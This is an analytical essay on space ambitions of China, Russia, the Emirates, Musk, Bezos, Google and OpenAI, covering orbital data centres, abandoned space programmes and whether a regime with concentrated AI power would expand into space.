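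Google expects launch prices to reach $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, because SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. At that rate, getting from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 a kilogram to $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes of cargo. A Starship carrying 200 tonnes would need 1,800 flights to launch that much, or 180 a year for ten years. The current Starship should lift only half as much per flight, and it had reached orbit twice by early December 2026. Google acknowledges in its paper that small changes in the assumed starting point shift the estimate a great deal.

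Other estimates differ more about the 2030s than about today. Forethought thinks orbital solar power would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if launch prices fell to about $250 a kilogram, and less than every current source at about $50. It doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but finds it credible that most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. The consultancy BCG estimates that an orbital data centre today costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground, and thinks orbit is unlikely to compete on cost even once it is technically feasible at scale. Much depends on whether SpaceX can reuse all of Starship as routinely as it reuses Falcon boosters.

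### Chips that nobody can repair

Repair is a more serious engineering problem than heat. Technicians replace failed chips in ordinary data centres, but a chip that fails in orbit stays out of service, and the panels and radiators that served it are wasted too. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's records from training Llama 3. At that rate, only 62% would still work after five years (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

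Operators can allow for failures by launching more hardware than the customer needs. Forethought estimates that failures would require about 38% more panels, radiators and other supporting hardware over five years. An increase of that size would raise Google's launch cost figure from $810 to about $1,120 per kilowatt-year, which is still within the range of what power costs on the ground. Owners replace AI chips every few years anyway because newer ones are much better.

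The 9% could be too high, because a restart may have fixed some of the faults behind the roughly 220 interruptions that Meta recorded from processors or their memory, in 54 days on some 16,000 processors. It could also be too low, because those machines had not been through a rocket launch and were not flying through radiation. Only long tests in orbit can establish the failure rate there.

Google has begun such tests. Google and the satellite company Planet Labs launched the first Suncatcher prototype on a SpaceX rocket in October 2026, and Google reported that it was working as expected, according to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026). New Glenn should carry more satellites in early 2029, each with about as much computing power as one rack of servers. In *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project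 Suncatcher launch*, Beals (2026) calls the project a long-term "moonshot", Google's usual word for an ambitious experiment that may fail.

Those steps are a small commitment for a company of Google's size. If the chips failed early or Starship stayed expensive, Google could stop after the 2029 flight and lose little. But it has some reason to want Blue Origin to succeed. SpaceX offers the cheapest launches to orbit and also owns a competing AI company, so Google would not want to depend on it for a large network.

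### Altman's interest in rockets

Altman has talked about computing in space since at least July 2025, when he wondered on a podcast whether data centres might eventually cover much of the world, then suggested that people might build "a big Dyson sphere" instead. He was speculating and did not propose a project. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that collect nearly all of its light. The structures would probably be a vast swarm of separate satellites, because a solid shell could not hold its position.

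In the summer and autumn of 2025, Sam Altman held talks with Stoke Space, a start-up near Seattle that is developing a fully reusable rocket. He considered raising money for a partnership or a controlling stake, but the talks were no longer active by December, according to GeekWire. BGR's *Sam Altman Wants OpenAI To Go To Space* contrasts his aim of building solar-powered data centres with Musk's wish to send people to Mars.

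In February 2026, a few weeks after SpaceX applied to launch its million satellites, Altman told an Indian newspaper that putting data centres in space was "ridiculous" at present. TechRadar reports that he pointed to the cost of launch compared with the cost of power on Earth and asked how anyone would fix a broken chip in space. He added, "It will make sense someday," according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. In July, after Musk accused him of fraud, he replied that Musk was the one selling investors space data centres as a short-term prospect.

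Five months later OpenAI invested in Blue Origin, which plans to spend part of the money on Project Sunrise. The investment is compatible with Altman's earlier statements, because he objected to the timing, and an investor can buy shares now in something that will pay off in the 2030s. OpenAI also benefits if SpaceX has a strong competitor. It has not disclosed how much it invested, so the purchase shows little about how badly Altman wants computing in orbit. In 2021 he made his best-known personal investment in energy, putting $375 million into Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion on the ground.

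Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has made a larger personal commitment. In March 2025 he took control of Relativity Space, a Californian rocket company that was short of money, and became its chief executive. Two months later he confirmed on X that he had orbital data centres in mind. He had recently told Congress that American data centres might need another 67 gigawatts of power by 2030. Relativity's only attempt to reach orbit, in 2023, failed. The larger rocket it is now developing could also launch ordinary satellites, so Schmidt can recover some of his money even if orbital computing never makes any.

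### How far the demand for energy would go

A company that sells AI could want a gigawatt of power in orbit even if its owner had no interest in space. China's Moon landing depends on an audience and Musk's city on someone who wants it built, but customers for cheap power don't care where it comes from. If one company cut its costs by moving to orbit, its competitors would have to follow or charge more, whatever their leaders thought about humanity's future.

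The motive therefore depends on the price of energy on Earth. If Helion's reactors worked, or if governments made it easier to build power stations, companies could lose interest in orbit within a few years. Much faster progress in AI might not speed up the move to orbit. Forethought suggests that in a sudden industrial boom, companies might first burn more of Earth's oil and gas because it would be quicker, and move to space later.

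Some may also hope to escape regulation. Forethought notes that it is unclear which laws would apply to AI developers in orbit. A narrow regime might like computers that no foreign police force could reach. But satellites need launch licences and radio frequencies, and the country that grants these is responsible for the satellites under the Outer Space Treaty. A company can choose among many countries when it builds a data centre on the ground, so moving to space might leave it with less choice.

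If demand kept growing, industry could eventually use the Sun's entire output, which is about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses now. Energy use would reach that level in about a thousand years at Bezos's figure of 3% growth a year, or in 44 years if it doubled every year. A Dyson sphere, which would capture that output, would be the end point of the third expansion level, industry using off-Earth materials and energy. It could exist without anyone living off Earth.

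The fourth level needs a different reason, because keeping people in orbit requires air, food and a way home, which would make the electricity more expensive. Bezos expects robots to do most of the work. Technicians might visit to repair machines, but a company would have no commercial reason to house their families or make sure they could survive without Earth.

The commercial motive almost disappears beyond the Solar System. A customer who sent a question to a data centre at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for the answer, and energy collected there could not practically be sent home. A ruler who wanted as much computation as possible, wherever it took place, might still build there, but would be pursuing computation as an end in itself rather than meeting a demand for power.

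Space industry would still make settlement cheaper for anyone who already wanted it. A swarm of solar collectors on that scale would require factories on the Moon or the asteroids that could make most of their own replacement parts. The same factories could build the hull of an O'Neill station or a probe to another star. Blue Origin's solar cells could power a lunar town as well as a lunar data centre.

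## Space plans that were announced and then dropped

The rulers and business owners described so far have mostly postponed their main goals in space without giving them up, so it is hard to say how much giving them up would harm them. Other sponsors did give up, and hardly any of them suffered much for it. Some had spent very little.

### Four private plans

Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, his interstellar probe project, in April 2016. Lasers with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push a four-metre-wide sail weighing about a gram to a fifth of the speed of light. Milner pledged $100 million for research into whether this could work.

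Milner seems to have spent only a small part of that money. Philip Lubin, a physicist whose work inspired the project, puts the total at about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. Lubin's group received less than $200,000 over eight years. James Benford, who led the team working on the sail, calls the $4.5 million figure absurd in *Starshot Is a Success* (2026) and estimates $25 million, a quarter of the pledge. The two estimates are only partly comparable because Benford includes meetings, advisers and staff as well as contracts.

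Nobody announced that Starshot was over. Its director, Pete Worden, told the magazine by email that it was "on hold". Benford says that Milner's organisation paused it in 2024 to look for wider support, and that the research had met its aim of checking for fatal flaws. But the researchers have moved to other projects, and a summary report from September 2023 has not been published.

The most likely reason for stopping is that the goal was too far off. Lasers cost about $100 per watt, which comes to $10 trillion for 100 gigawatts. The project needed the price to fall to between one and five cents per watt, or at most $5 billion in total. Milner had hoped for a launch within 20 years, but one of the physicists involved came to expect 30 or 40. Milner was 54 at the announcement. Even if the launch had met his schedule, the flight would have taken 20 years and the signal four more to return,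 so he would have been 98 when the first pictures arrived. The only visible penalty for stopping was a critical magazine cover story.

Planetary Resources set out in 2012 to mine asteroids. Its investors included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google and the film director James Cameron. It raised about $50 million, according to de Selding's *Planetary Resources debacle threatens Luxembourg’s New Space-friendly policy*. The company built three small test satellites, lost one in a rocket failure, and never sent anything to an asteroid.

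SpaceNews reported that the company ran short of money after a large mining firm put off a planned investment. In 2018 its staff fell from about 70 to about 10, and a blockchain company bought what was left (Zaleski, 2018, *How the Space Mining Industry Came Down to Earth*). Its chief executive, Chris Lewicki, later told GeekWire that asteroid mining was "not a topic that is fundable yet". Yet $50 million was about a thousandth of Page's fortune at the time. He could easily have kept the company going, so it ran out of money because its rich backers no longer wanted to pay.

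Luxembourg's government had also invested, and it lost at least €12 million. No other sponsor of the four private plans answered to voters, and the loss became part of a political dispute after an election. "We lost our money," the deputy prime minister, Etienne Schneider, told GeekWire a year later, but he said the country would keep investing in space companies.

In December 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, announced Stratolaunch, a company that would build an aeroplane with a wingspan of 117 metres, the widest in the world, and launch rockets from it in mid-air. He expected the first launch in 2016. *Delayed takeoff*, in The Space Review, reports that Stratolaunch had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the plane by 2019. During those years the company changed its choice of rocket several times, and many satellites became too small to need such a large plane. Its chief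 executive said in 2017 that Allen was not "out to get a return on investment".

Allen died in October 2018. Three months later Stratolaunch stopped developing its own rockets, and a year after his death it had a new owner. His sister Jody, who ran the estate, was cutting back many of his businesses, GeekWire reported. The company's plane did fly, and now launches hypersonic test vehicles. The business had looked weak for years, but Allen was willing to pay for it until he died. His heirs suffered no penalty for giving up the rockets, and probably saved a great deal of money.

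In 2018 the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa promised to take a group of artists around the Moon on Starship by the end of 2023. He cancelled the trip on 1 June 2024 because SpaceX still had no firm date, according to dearMoon's *Notice of Project Cancellation* (2024). He was right to doubt the schedule, since Starship did not reach orbit until September 2026. But he also had less reason to go after visiting the International Space Station in 2021, and Moon Monday pointed out that his fortune had halved since he booked the flight.

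Maezawa may have lost a deposit, but his agreement with SpaceX is secret. He apparently gave his chosen companions no warning. One of them, the photographer Rhiannon Adam, wrote that he had "wasted two years of our lives", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk’s First Starship Customer Calls it Quits* (2024). Such criticism was the only public penalty he faced.

### The Moon landing that the Soviet Union denied

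The Soviet attempt to put a cosmonaut on the Moon cost far more than any of these. Nikita Khrushchev approved it in August 1964, more than three years after John F. Kennedy had set the same goal for America. Estimates of its cost range from under 3 billion to 4.5 billion roubles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990).

The Soviet moon plan depended on the N1, a rocket with 30 engines in its first stage. Engineers never tested that stage on the ground, because they lacked the money and time to build a test site (Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*). All four launches failed. The second destroyed its launch pad 13 days before Apollo 11 launched.

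Soviet work on the N1 Moon rocket continued for almost five years after the Americans landed. The engineers prepared two improved rockets and hoped to start sending crews in 1975. In early May 1974 Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry, called a meeting to decide the rocket's fate without inviting Vasily Mishin, who led the project. The outcome was settled in advance, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*. Mishin lost his job, and his replacement, Valentin Glushko, who had long opposed the N1, ordered its destruction. Contractors complained to their ministries, and officers at the launch site sent the party a letter of protest, but nobody reversed the decision. People at the site used pieces of the rockets as sheds and gazebos.

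The rocket's failures gave Ustinov a strong argument for stopping, but the end of the race mattered too. Repeating Apollo years later would have brought no glory and would have revealed that the Soviet Union had been trying all along and had done worse. A lack of money contributed to the failures in the 1960s, but it can't fully explain the decision to stop. The government went on to spend 14 billion roubles, at least three times the cost of the Moon project, on a copy of the American space shuttle that flew only once, without a crew.

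Soviet leaders suffered almost no damage to their reputations, because they had never told the public about the project. After Apollo 11 they denied having been in a race to the Moon, and many people in the West believed them. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes how censors kept the story out of print until August 1989. The engineer in charge lost his career, but Ustinov became minister of defence in 1976.

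### The early end of Apollo

America's Apollo programme, which cost about $25 billion, ended early even though it had succeeded. NASA had planned ten landings. It cancelled one in January 1970, less than six months after Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, and two more that September, according to Scientific American's *Down to Earth*. Apollo 13 failed to land between the two rounds of cuts, so only six crews reached the surface.

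Cancelling the last Apollo flights saved little because NASA had already built most of the hardware. The September cuts reduced that year's Apollo budget by $42 million according to AmericaSpace's *‘A Nation of Quitters’* (2015), or $50 million according to the NASA history *Moonport*. Either sum is no more than 0.2% of what Apollo had cost. Some of the unused equipment is now in museums.

President Richard Nixon called the week of the first Moon landing the greatest since the Creation. By December 1969 he was telling colleagues he saw no need for six more trips, according to *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (Logsdon, 2014). After the accident on Apollo 13, he feared that astronauts would die. In 1971 he tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17, but his advisers talked him out of it. One of them, Caspar Weinberger, warned that stopping would suggest America's best years were behind it.

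Nixon also rejected NASA's proposal to send people to Mars in the 1980s. From then on, the space programme had to compete for money with other domestic programmes, and had no new goal on the scale of Apollo (The Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014)). The Moon landing in July 1969 had already achieved Kennedy's aim of beating the Soviet Union.

Much of the harm from the cutbacks fell on workers. NASA announced in July 1970 that it would cut 900 jobs by October, and drivers in Florida had stickers reading "Apollo 14: One Giant Leap for Unemployment". Nixon still won 49 of the 50 states in November 1972, a month before the last Apollo crew flew to the Moon.

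### America between the Moon and Mars

Successive American presidents have changed where they plan to send astronauts. In 1989 George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon, but the plan failed for lack of money. His son proposed it again in 2004, with a landing by 2020. Barack Obama ended that programme, Constellation, in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it. He chose an asteroid as the next destination, followed by Mars. Donald Trump turned back to the Moon in 2017, and Joe Biden kept that goal.

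In his second inaugural address, in January 2025, Trump promised an American flag on Mars. His first budget proposal asked for about $1 billion towards a crewed flight there. It would also have cancelled the Gateway station immediately and retired NASA's Moon rocket and its crew capsule, Orion, after a single landing. Within a week Congress was moving to protect all three with a $10 billion amendment, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, February 2026* (2026). Congress later banned NASA from moving Artemis money into commercial transport to Mars. In December 2025 Trump ordered a Moon landing by 2028 and the first parts of a base by 2030. The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania* (2026) notes that the order mentioned Mars only in passing.

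NASA changed its Moon plan in March 2026, pausing the Gateway and planning to spend $20 billion over seven years on a base on the surface (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan*, 2026). By November it had announced contracts worth up to $10 billion and was aiming to have a base by 2032 (Dinner, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*, 2026).

### Do coalitions keep goals better than individuals?

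Casey Dreier, who wrote the Planetary Society's newsletter, concludes from the failed turn to Mars that "political coalitions are stable" and "one-person endeavors are not." In his view, Artemis survived because it combined the shuttle's old workforce, newer space companies, foreign partners and politicians worried about China. Each group had its own reason to defend the programme, so it did not depend on any president's enthusiasm.

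The defeat of the 2025 budget proposal supports this. The president wanted to close a factory but needed the votes of politicians whose constituents worked there, and he did not get them. Stratolaunch and dearMoon, by contrast, each depended on one man.

American space coalitions have protected jobs better than goals. Under George W. Bush, NASA began designing the Orion capsule to take astronauts to the Moon. When Obama cancelled the planned Moon landing, Congress saved the capsule, and NASA then planned to fly it to an asteroid. Under Trump, NASA again planned to send it to the Moon. The contractors kept their work throughout.

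NASA stopped the Gateway even though it had nearly everything that is supposed to make a programme hard to end. Congress had passed a law the year before that provided $2.6 billion to finish the station, and Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were partners. Jared Isaacman, NASA's head, was careful to call the decision a pause, much as Worden had done with Starshot. Senator Ted Cruz, who had put the money into the law, welcomed the idea of a Moon base. A base also needs contractors, so the politicians who had supported the station could accept the change without losing much.

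Some individuals have also been steadier than any government. Elon Musk has wanted a city on Mars for about 25 years, although he now puts the Moon first, and Jeff Bezos was Blue Origin's only funder for 26 years. No American plan to send people beyond Earth orbit has lasted half as long. This shows that one person's goal can outlast several presidencies, but the comparison favours individuals unfairly, because Musk and Bezos are famous partly for persisting. Milner and Maezawa gave up within eight years.

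Hundreds of organisations worked on the Soviet N1 rocket, and many of them objected when Ustinov ended it, but none could stop him. The contractors in China's crewed programme have no such power either, yet the programme has continued under three party leaders. A large coalition therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for a programme to survive. It makes a programme hard to end only where some of its members can block the decision, as Congress can.

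A narrow regime has no such members. Its ruler could still worry about looking weak, as Nixon did after Apollo 13, but would not need anyone's consent to stop.

### Which causes would remain

The table sorts the reasons for eight reversals. The entries are judgements, since sponsors seldom explain themselves fully and several causes often worked together.

| Programme | Loss of a rival | Death or change of leader | Money | Technical trouble | More attractive goal |
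|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starshot | – | – | Partly | Main | – |
| Planetary Resources | – | – | Main | Partly | – |
| Stratolaunch | – | Main | Partly | – | – |
| dearMoon | – | – | Possibly | Main | – |
| Soviet Moon landing | Main | – | Partly | Main | Partly |
| Last Apollo landings | Main | Partly | Main | – | – |
| Constellation | – | Partly | Main | Partly | Partly |
| Gateway | – | – | Partly | – | Main |

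A regime with concentrated AI power would have no rival. If its leaders had wanted to reach the Moon or Mars mainly to beat somebody, they would lack that reason from the start, as Nixon did after the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon.

A ruler's death might matter less to a space project than the founder's death did to Stratolaunch, because AI systems could continue to carry out the ruler's wishes, as 80,000 Hours suggests. This would help only if the ruler still wanted the project when they died, and leaders can change their minds quickly. Nixon went from celebrating the first Moon landing to doubting the later ones in five months.

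Money would also be a smaller obstacle if AI systems did most of the work, but a ruler who controlled a whole economy would still have to decide how to use it. Planetary Resources failed even though some of its investors could have paid its bills many times over. A ruler with plenty of resources can likewise leave a project without them by choosing to use them elsewhere.

Technical problems would remain, though advanced AI might solve many of them faster. Starshot needed decades that Milner did not have, but a regime that expected to last for centuries could wait for cheaper lasers.

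Of the five causes of dropped plans, concentrated power would do least to remove the emergence of a more attractive goal. A ruler might come to prefer another destination or something on Earth, and nobody could hold them to the old plan.

Waiting might also be the better choice. Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist who worked on Starshot, told Scientific American that technology now changes too quickly for a project lasting centuries to make sense, because the people who finished it would have no use for the early work. Journeys to the stars have the same problem. A probe that left today at 10% of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star. If engineers could double the speed within 15 years, a probe launched at the end of that time would take 21 years and arrive six years before the first one.

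A regime whose AI systems kept improving its spacecraft would have good reason to postpone its departure. Waiting would make sense only while the improvements were large, so a ruler who wanted to go would eventually leave. Until then, outsiders would find it hard to tell that ruler from one who had lost interest.

### Failures that left no trace

All these programmes either attracted attention or left documents for historians to find. Even so, a journalist had to establish that Starshot had stopped, and Soviet citizens could not read about their country's Moon rocket until twenty years after Apollo 11. A ruler who discussed a Mars base with a few advisers and then forgot about it may have left no record.

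This gap means that people probably abandon space plans more often than the known cases suggest, and that they probably suffer less for it on average, because a sponsor whom nobody was watching has no public promise to break. Interstellar research offers some half-forgotten examples. The 100 Year Starship programme, which the American government helped to found, and private groups such as the Tau Zero Foundation and Project Icarus all hoped to prepare for flights to other stars. Scientific American reports that none has achieved much.

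New sponsors may also take up a goal after earlier ones drop it. In February 2025 the company Karman+ raised $20 million to mine asteroids for water. Its co-founder, Teun van den Dries, told The Space Review that he had cheered on the previous generation of asteroid-mining companies and watched them collapse.

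## What the ambitions share and where they differ

None of the seven actors has paid for all of its declared ambitions. The table shows the highest expansion level each has declared and the highest it has started to fund.

| Actor | Highest level declared | Highest level funded | Main stated motive | Who can cancel | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Outpost on the Moon; a state company is studying industry | Outpost in Earth orbit; visits to the Moon | Science and national strength | The Communist Party's top leaders | Months behind the leaders |
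| Russia | Outpost on the Moon | Outpost in Earth orbit; robotic visits to the Moon | Status, science and the economy | Putin | Far behind |
| United Arab Emirates | Settlement on Mars | Visits | Skills for an economy after oil | The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai | Investor and host, dependent on American chips |
| Musk | Settlement on the Moon and Mars | Industry, at an early stage | Humanity's survival | Musk | Controls xAI |
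| Bezos | Settlement in rotating stations | Industry, at an early stage | Growth without ruining Earth | Bezos | Part-owner of Amazon, co-head of an AI start-up |
| Google | Industry | Industry, as a prototype | Power for AI | Its management | Among the leaders |
| Altman and OpenAI | Industry | A stake in Blue Origin | Power for AI | Altman and OpenAI's board | Among the leaders |

Only the Emirates, Musk and Bezos have declared a goal of settling space. Google and OpenAI have some of the best AI models in the world but want only to put computing in orbit. A strong position in AI is not associated with a wish to settle space in these seven cases, though they are too few to establish a general rule.

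The stated motives all sound good, and actors adjust them to their audience. *The Effect of Military Incentives on Civil Space Development* (Tilley, 2025) found that military terms became rarer in China's space white papers over the years, while talk of cooperation and peace became much more common. During the same period, China developed civilian space technology that its armed forces could use.

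### Does autocracy predict ambition?

Only three countries have launched their own astronauts, and two of them, the Soviet Union and China, had Communist governments. This is weak evidence that autocracies want more from space, because all three countries were also large, nuclear-armed powers with rivals, and any of these traits could explain their programmes.

The political scientist Bryan Early tried to separate such causes in *Exploring the Final Frontier* (2014), a statistical study of how civil space programmes spread. The world had no civilian space agencies in 1950 and 48 by 2000, according to Early's figures, cited in Garvin's *Launching Latin America* (2014). By then 37 countries could operate satellites and nine could launch them. Early found that countries with intercontinental missile programmes were much more likely to create a space agency, probably because these missiles and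 space rockets share many parts.

Tilley looked at how much countries spent after they had a space agency. The data cover forty countries from 1980 to 2022, about 900 country-years, and measure civil space research as a percentage of each government's research budget. The model compares each country with itself over time and controls for national output, military spending, missiles, aircraft and several other factors. It includes a democracy score from 0 to 1.

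The democracy score made no clear difference. In Tilley's main estimate, a fully democratic country would spend 2.3 percentage points more of its research budget on civil space than a fully autocratic one. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or slightly favour autocracies.

Missiles and conflict mattered more. Each year in the previous five that a country had spent in a militarised dispute went with another 0.2 percentage points of the research budget for civil space. Having an extra 1% of the world's ballistic missiles went with roughly a third of a point more. Tilley describes the missile effect as a 33% increase, but the coefficient of 33 makes sense only as the effect of going from none of the world's missiles to all of them.

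Smaller studies also point to wealth and rivalry. *How and why does space power develop over time?* (Dryden, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) found that income per person and the size of the armed forces predicted whether a country had a satellite at all. Its statistics did not include regime type, but its case studies suggested that a stable government helped whether or not it was democratic. *Vela* (2024), a proposal for a joint space mission, compared the budgets of five space agencies. It found that space and military spending rose together in two autocracies, China and Russia, and in the most powerful democracy, the United States, but not in Europe or Japan.

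Latin America seems to show the opposite. Brazil and Argentina competed in missiles, nuclear technology and space under military rule. Garvin found that the rivalry faded after both countries returned to democracy, and that space programmes then struggled to compete with social programmes because space won politicians few votes. But the Cold War was ending at about the same time and the two countries had begun to cooperate on nuclear safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the change democracy caused.

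Tilley's analysis could also have missed a real effect of autocracy. Most of the forty countries are rich democracies, and the analysis compares each country with itself over time, so a country that stayed autocratic throughout, such as China, adds almost nothing. The model also accounts for missiles. If autocracies build more missiles, and building missiles leads countries to invest in space, the model will leave out that part of autocracy's influence.

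There is some reason to suspect that autocracies spend more on space than democracies do. Brauner (2014) studied up to 112 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that autocracies spend a larger share of output on their armed forces. Blum (2020) estimated that becoming a democracy reduced a country's defence spending by 10% to 20%. Nobody seems to have found a similar effect for civil space spending after accounting for wealth and rivalry. Even if someone did, space budgets pay mostly for satellites, so the finding would be little evidence of who wants to settle Mars.

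### Prestige and the space club

*The Power of the Space Club* (Paikowsky, 2017) explains space programmes through how countries see their place in the world. Using case studies, many of them of countries outside the great powers, it argues that a country which thinks it deserves a say in world affairs is expected to have a space programme, so joining the "club" is a rational choice even when the direct benefits are small. Urban, reporting on a talk by Paikowsky, describes the club as a pyramid that countries climb by acquiring new abilities, where those near the top can help or block the others. Paikowsky said that Israel joined only as a result of meeting its own national needs, so membership need not be the aim.

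Prestige can also lead countries to react to each other. *The Dynamics of Prestige Races* describes contests in which states expand their abilities in response to what others have done or are expected to do. This fits Moon landings well, since the second or third country to land learns less than the first did but shows that it ranks with it.

Prestige matters to democracies as well as autocracies. NSI's *Ally, Adversary, and Partner Use of Space* found that many governments besides those of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea see space as a source of national pride. Leaders of the same democracy can also disagree about how much prestige matters. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), Dwight Eisenhower thought it was vanity and would not decide the Cold War, while Kennedy, who set out to put people on the Moon, thought it was central.

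The club theory is hard to test, because almost any space programme could be a bid for status. Tilley tested it by using the number of foreign diplomats a country hosts as a measure of its standing, and found at most a slight link with space spending. But the number of diplomats is a crude measure of how a government feels about its rank.

### Spending relative to means

China's government spent about $20.4 billion on space in 2025, according to New Space Economy. That is about 0.1% of the country's annual output of about $19.4 trillion. The share is roughly 0.25% for both the United States and Russia, 0.16% for Japan and 0.04% for India. China therefore spends a smaller share of its output on space than the United States and Japan do, although its programme is the second largest in the world.

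These percentages are rough. The OECD's *Strategic capabilities and competitiveness in the space economy* (2026) says China's civilian, commercial and military programmes overlap so much that outside estimates are only indicative. Military projects made up 46% of the American space budget in 2025, 25% of the French and 15% of the Japanese, excluding classified programmes. A country that spends heavily on spy satellites can therefore appear to care a lot about exploration. The totals also don't show how much is spent on lunar programmes.

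Bezos has put about $30 billion into Blue Origin over 26 years. The rest of his fortune, mostly Amazon shares, is worth very roughly $200 billion. If he had kept the $30 billion in cash, he would have about $230 billion, so he has spent about 13% of what he would otherwise own, or about 0.5% a year.

This isn't directly comparable to China's 0.1%, which is a share of annual income, not accumulated wealth. If China's national wealth is about five times its annual output, it spends 0.02% of that wealth on space each year, and Bezos's share is more than twenty times as large. But China's leaders also have to pay for pensions, schools and an army, while Bezos could lose the whole $30 billion without having to change how he lives.

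The 13% figure also leaves out the return on the investment. At Blue Origin's latest valuation, Bezos's stake could be worth about $130 billion, so on paper he has made a large profit. He could not have counted on that when he was funding the company, and the Amazon shares he sold to fund it have since risen a great deal. Musk took his biggest personal risk at the start, when he put into SpaceX about $100 million of the roughly $180 million he had made from the sale of PayPal. Customers, lenders and other shareholders now supply most of the money for Starship.

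### Near goals and distant promises

China and Russia fund goals they hope to reach within about ten years, and neither has officially promised a settlement. Musk and Bezos promise settlements and fund the rockets that could carry people there. The Emirates, like Musk, have promised a city, but they are not building it or a rocket to reach it.

States and magnates announce different goals partly because an announcement commits a state to more. When a goal enters a Chinese five-year plan, ministries and state companies have to act on it, so officials have reason to leave out a city that nobody knows how to build, while Musk can announce one in a social media post. A state that promised to settle the Moon would also worry other governments, because the Outer Space Treaty forbids it to claim territory there.

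Prestige also gives governments a reason to choose goals they can reach soon. A government gets credit for a landing on the day it happens, and the achievement is easy to understand. A settlement would take decades to become self-supporting, and most of the leaders who funded it would be out of office or dead by then.

Rockets also suit the magnates, but because they are the only part of a settlement plan that already has paying customers. Musk and Bezos can therefore spend years working towards a distant goal without having to choose between it and their businesses, much as China can gain prestige from each mission while working towards a possible future base.

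The contrast also comes partly from how these people ended up in the table. Rich people with no particular interest in living in space mostly did not start rocket companies, so they are not in it. The Soviet and Chinese programmes grew out of missile work, and the officials who run them today inherited an existing industry.

### Are the magnates selling an ideology?

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science journalist, thinks the magnates' visions are impractical and self-serving. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that they belong to an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, justifies the endless growth of its believers' companies, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, makes a related argument in *Astrotopia* (2022), comparing commercial space ambitions to the religious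 stories once used to justify European conquest.

Becker's practical objections are strong. Mars has poisonous soil, almost no air and little protection from radiation, and Earth would be easier to live on even after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Musk's supporters can answer that a separate population might survive a war or plague that reached everyone on Earth, but a well-stocked bunker would offer some of the same protection for far less money.

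Bezos's case for unending growth is weaker still. At 3% growth a year, energy use would exceed the Sun's output and, some eight hundred years later, the combined output of every star in the Milky Way. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could collect that energy in time. Moving into space would let growth continue for longer, but it would still have to slow eventually.

None of this shows that Musk and Bezos are insincere. The best reply to the marketing charge is that both men held these ideas, and risked money on them, long before the ideas were good for business. Bezos was talking about space colonies at eighteen, and Musk was planning his Martian greenhouse before he had a rocket company to promote. Marketing can explain why SpaceX put a picture of life on Mars in its prospectus, but it can't explain this earlier interest.

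This reply does not refute the charge of ideology, but it changes what follows from it. People who believe in an ideology act on it, sometimes at great harm to themselves and against good advice. If Becker is right that the magnates believe in salvation through technology, they are more likely to want expansion for its own sake than people who are only trying to raise a share price. The sincerity of Musk and Bezos is harder to judge because their belief has also made them rich, and they have seldom had to sacrifice anything for it in recent years.

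### What nobody has paid for

No actor in the table has funded a self-sustaining settlement or expansion beyond the Solar System. Breakthrough Starshot, the largest recent private effort to reach another star, spent at most about $25 million, according to its participants' estimates. China's government spends over 800 times that amount on space every year.

The lack of farms and factories for Mars doesn't prove that Musk has no intention of building a city, since it makes sense to build the rocket first. But some of the work would take many years and doesn't need Starship. Nobody knows whether mammals can reproduce and grow up healthy over several generations in Martian gravity, and a city that had to keep importing adults from Earth would not be self-sustaining. A small spinning satellite carrying mice could begin to answer the question. Students at MIT and other universities designed one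 in the 2000s to study mice in Martian gravity for five weeks, but gave up in 2009 because they could not raise the money.

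## Would these ambitions survive the concentration of AI power?

To conclude from today's space plans that a regime with concentrated AI power would expand into space, one has to accept five premises.

1. The people who gain such power will be those who have space plans today, or people much like them.
2. Their declarations and spending reflect a real wish to expand.
3. They would still have a reason to expand once they had no rivals, audiences or customers.
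4. The wish would last, in them or their successors, until they acted on it.
5. Expansion would be possible at a price they were willing to pay.

The argument's conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each of the five premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance that all five were true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But the regime might expand even if one of the premises were false, since a ruler who had never mentioned space could take an interest in it later.

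The new rulers probably would not resemble today's space planners. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. Xi, Musk and Altman each belong to one of these groups, but most heads of state and nearly all generals have never said they want to send people beyond Earth orbit.

### How far the evidence should move an observer

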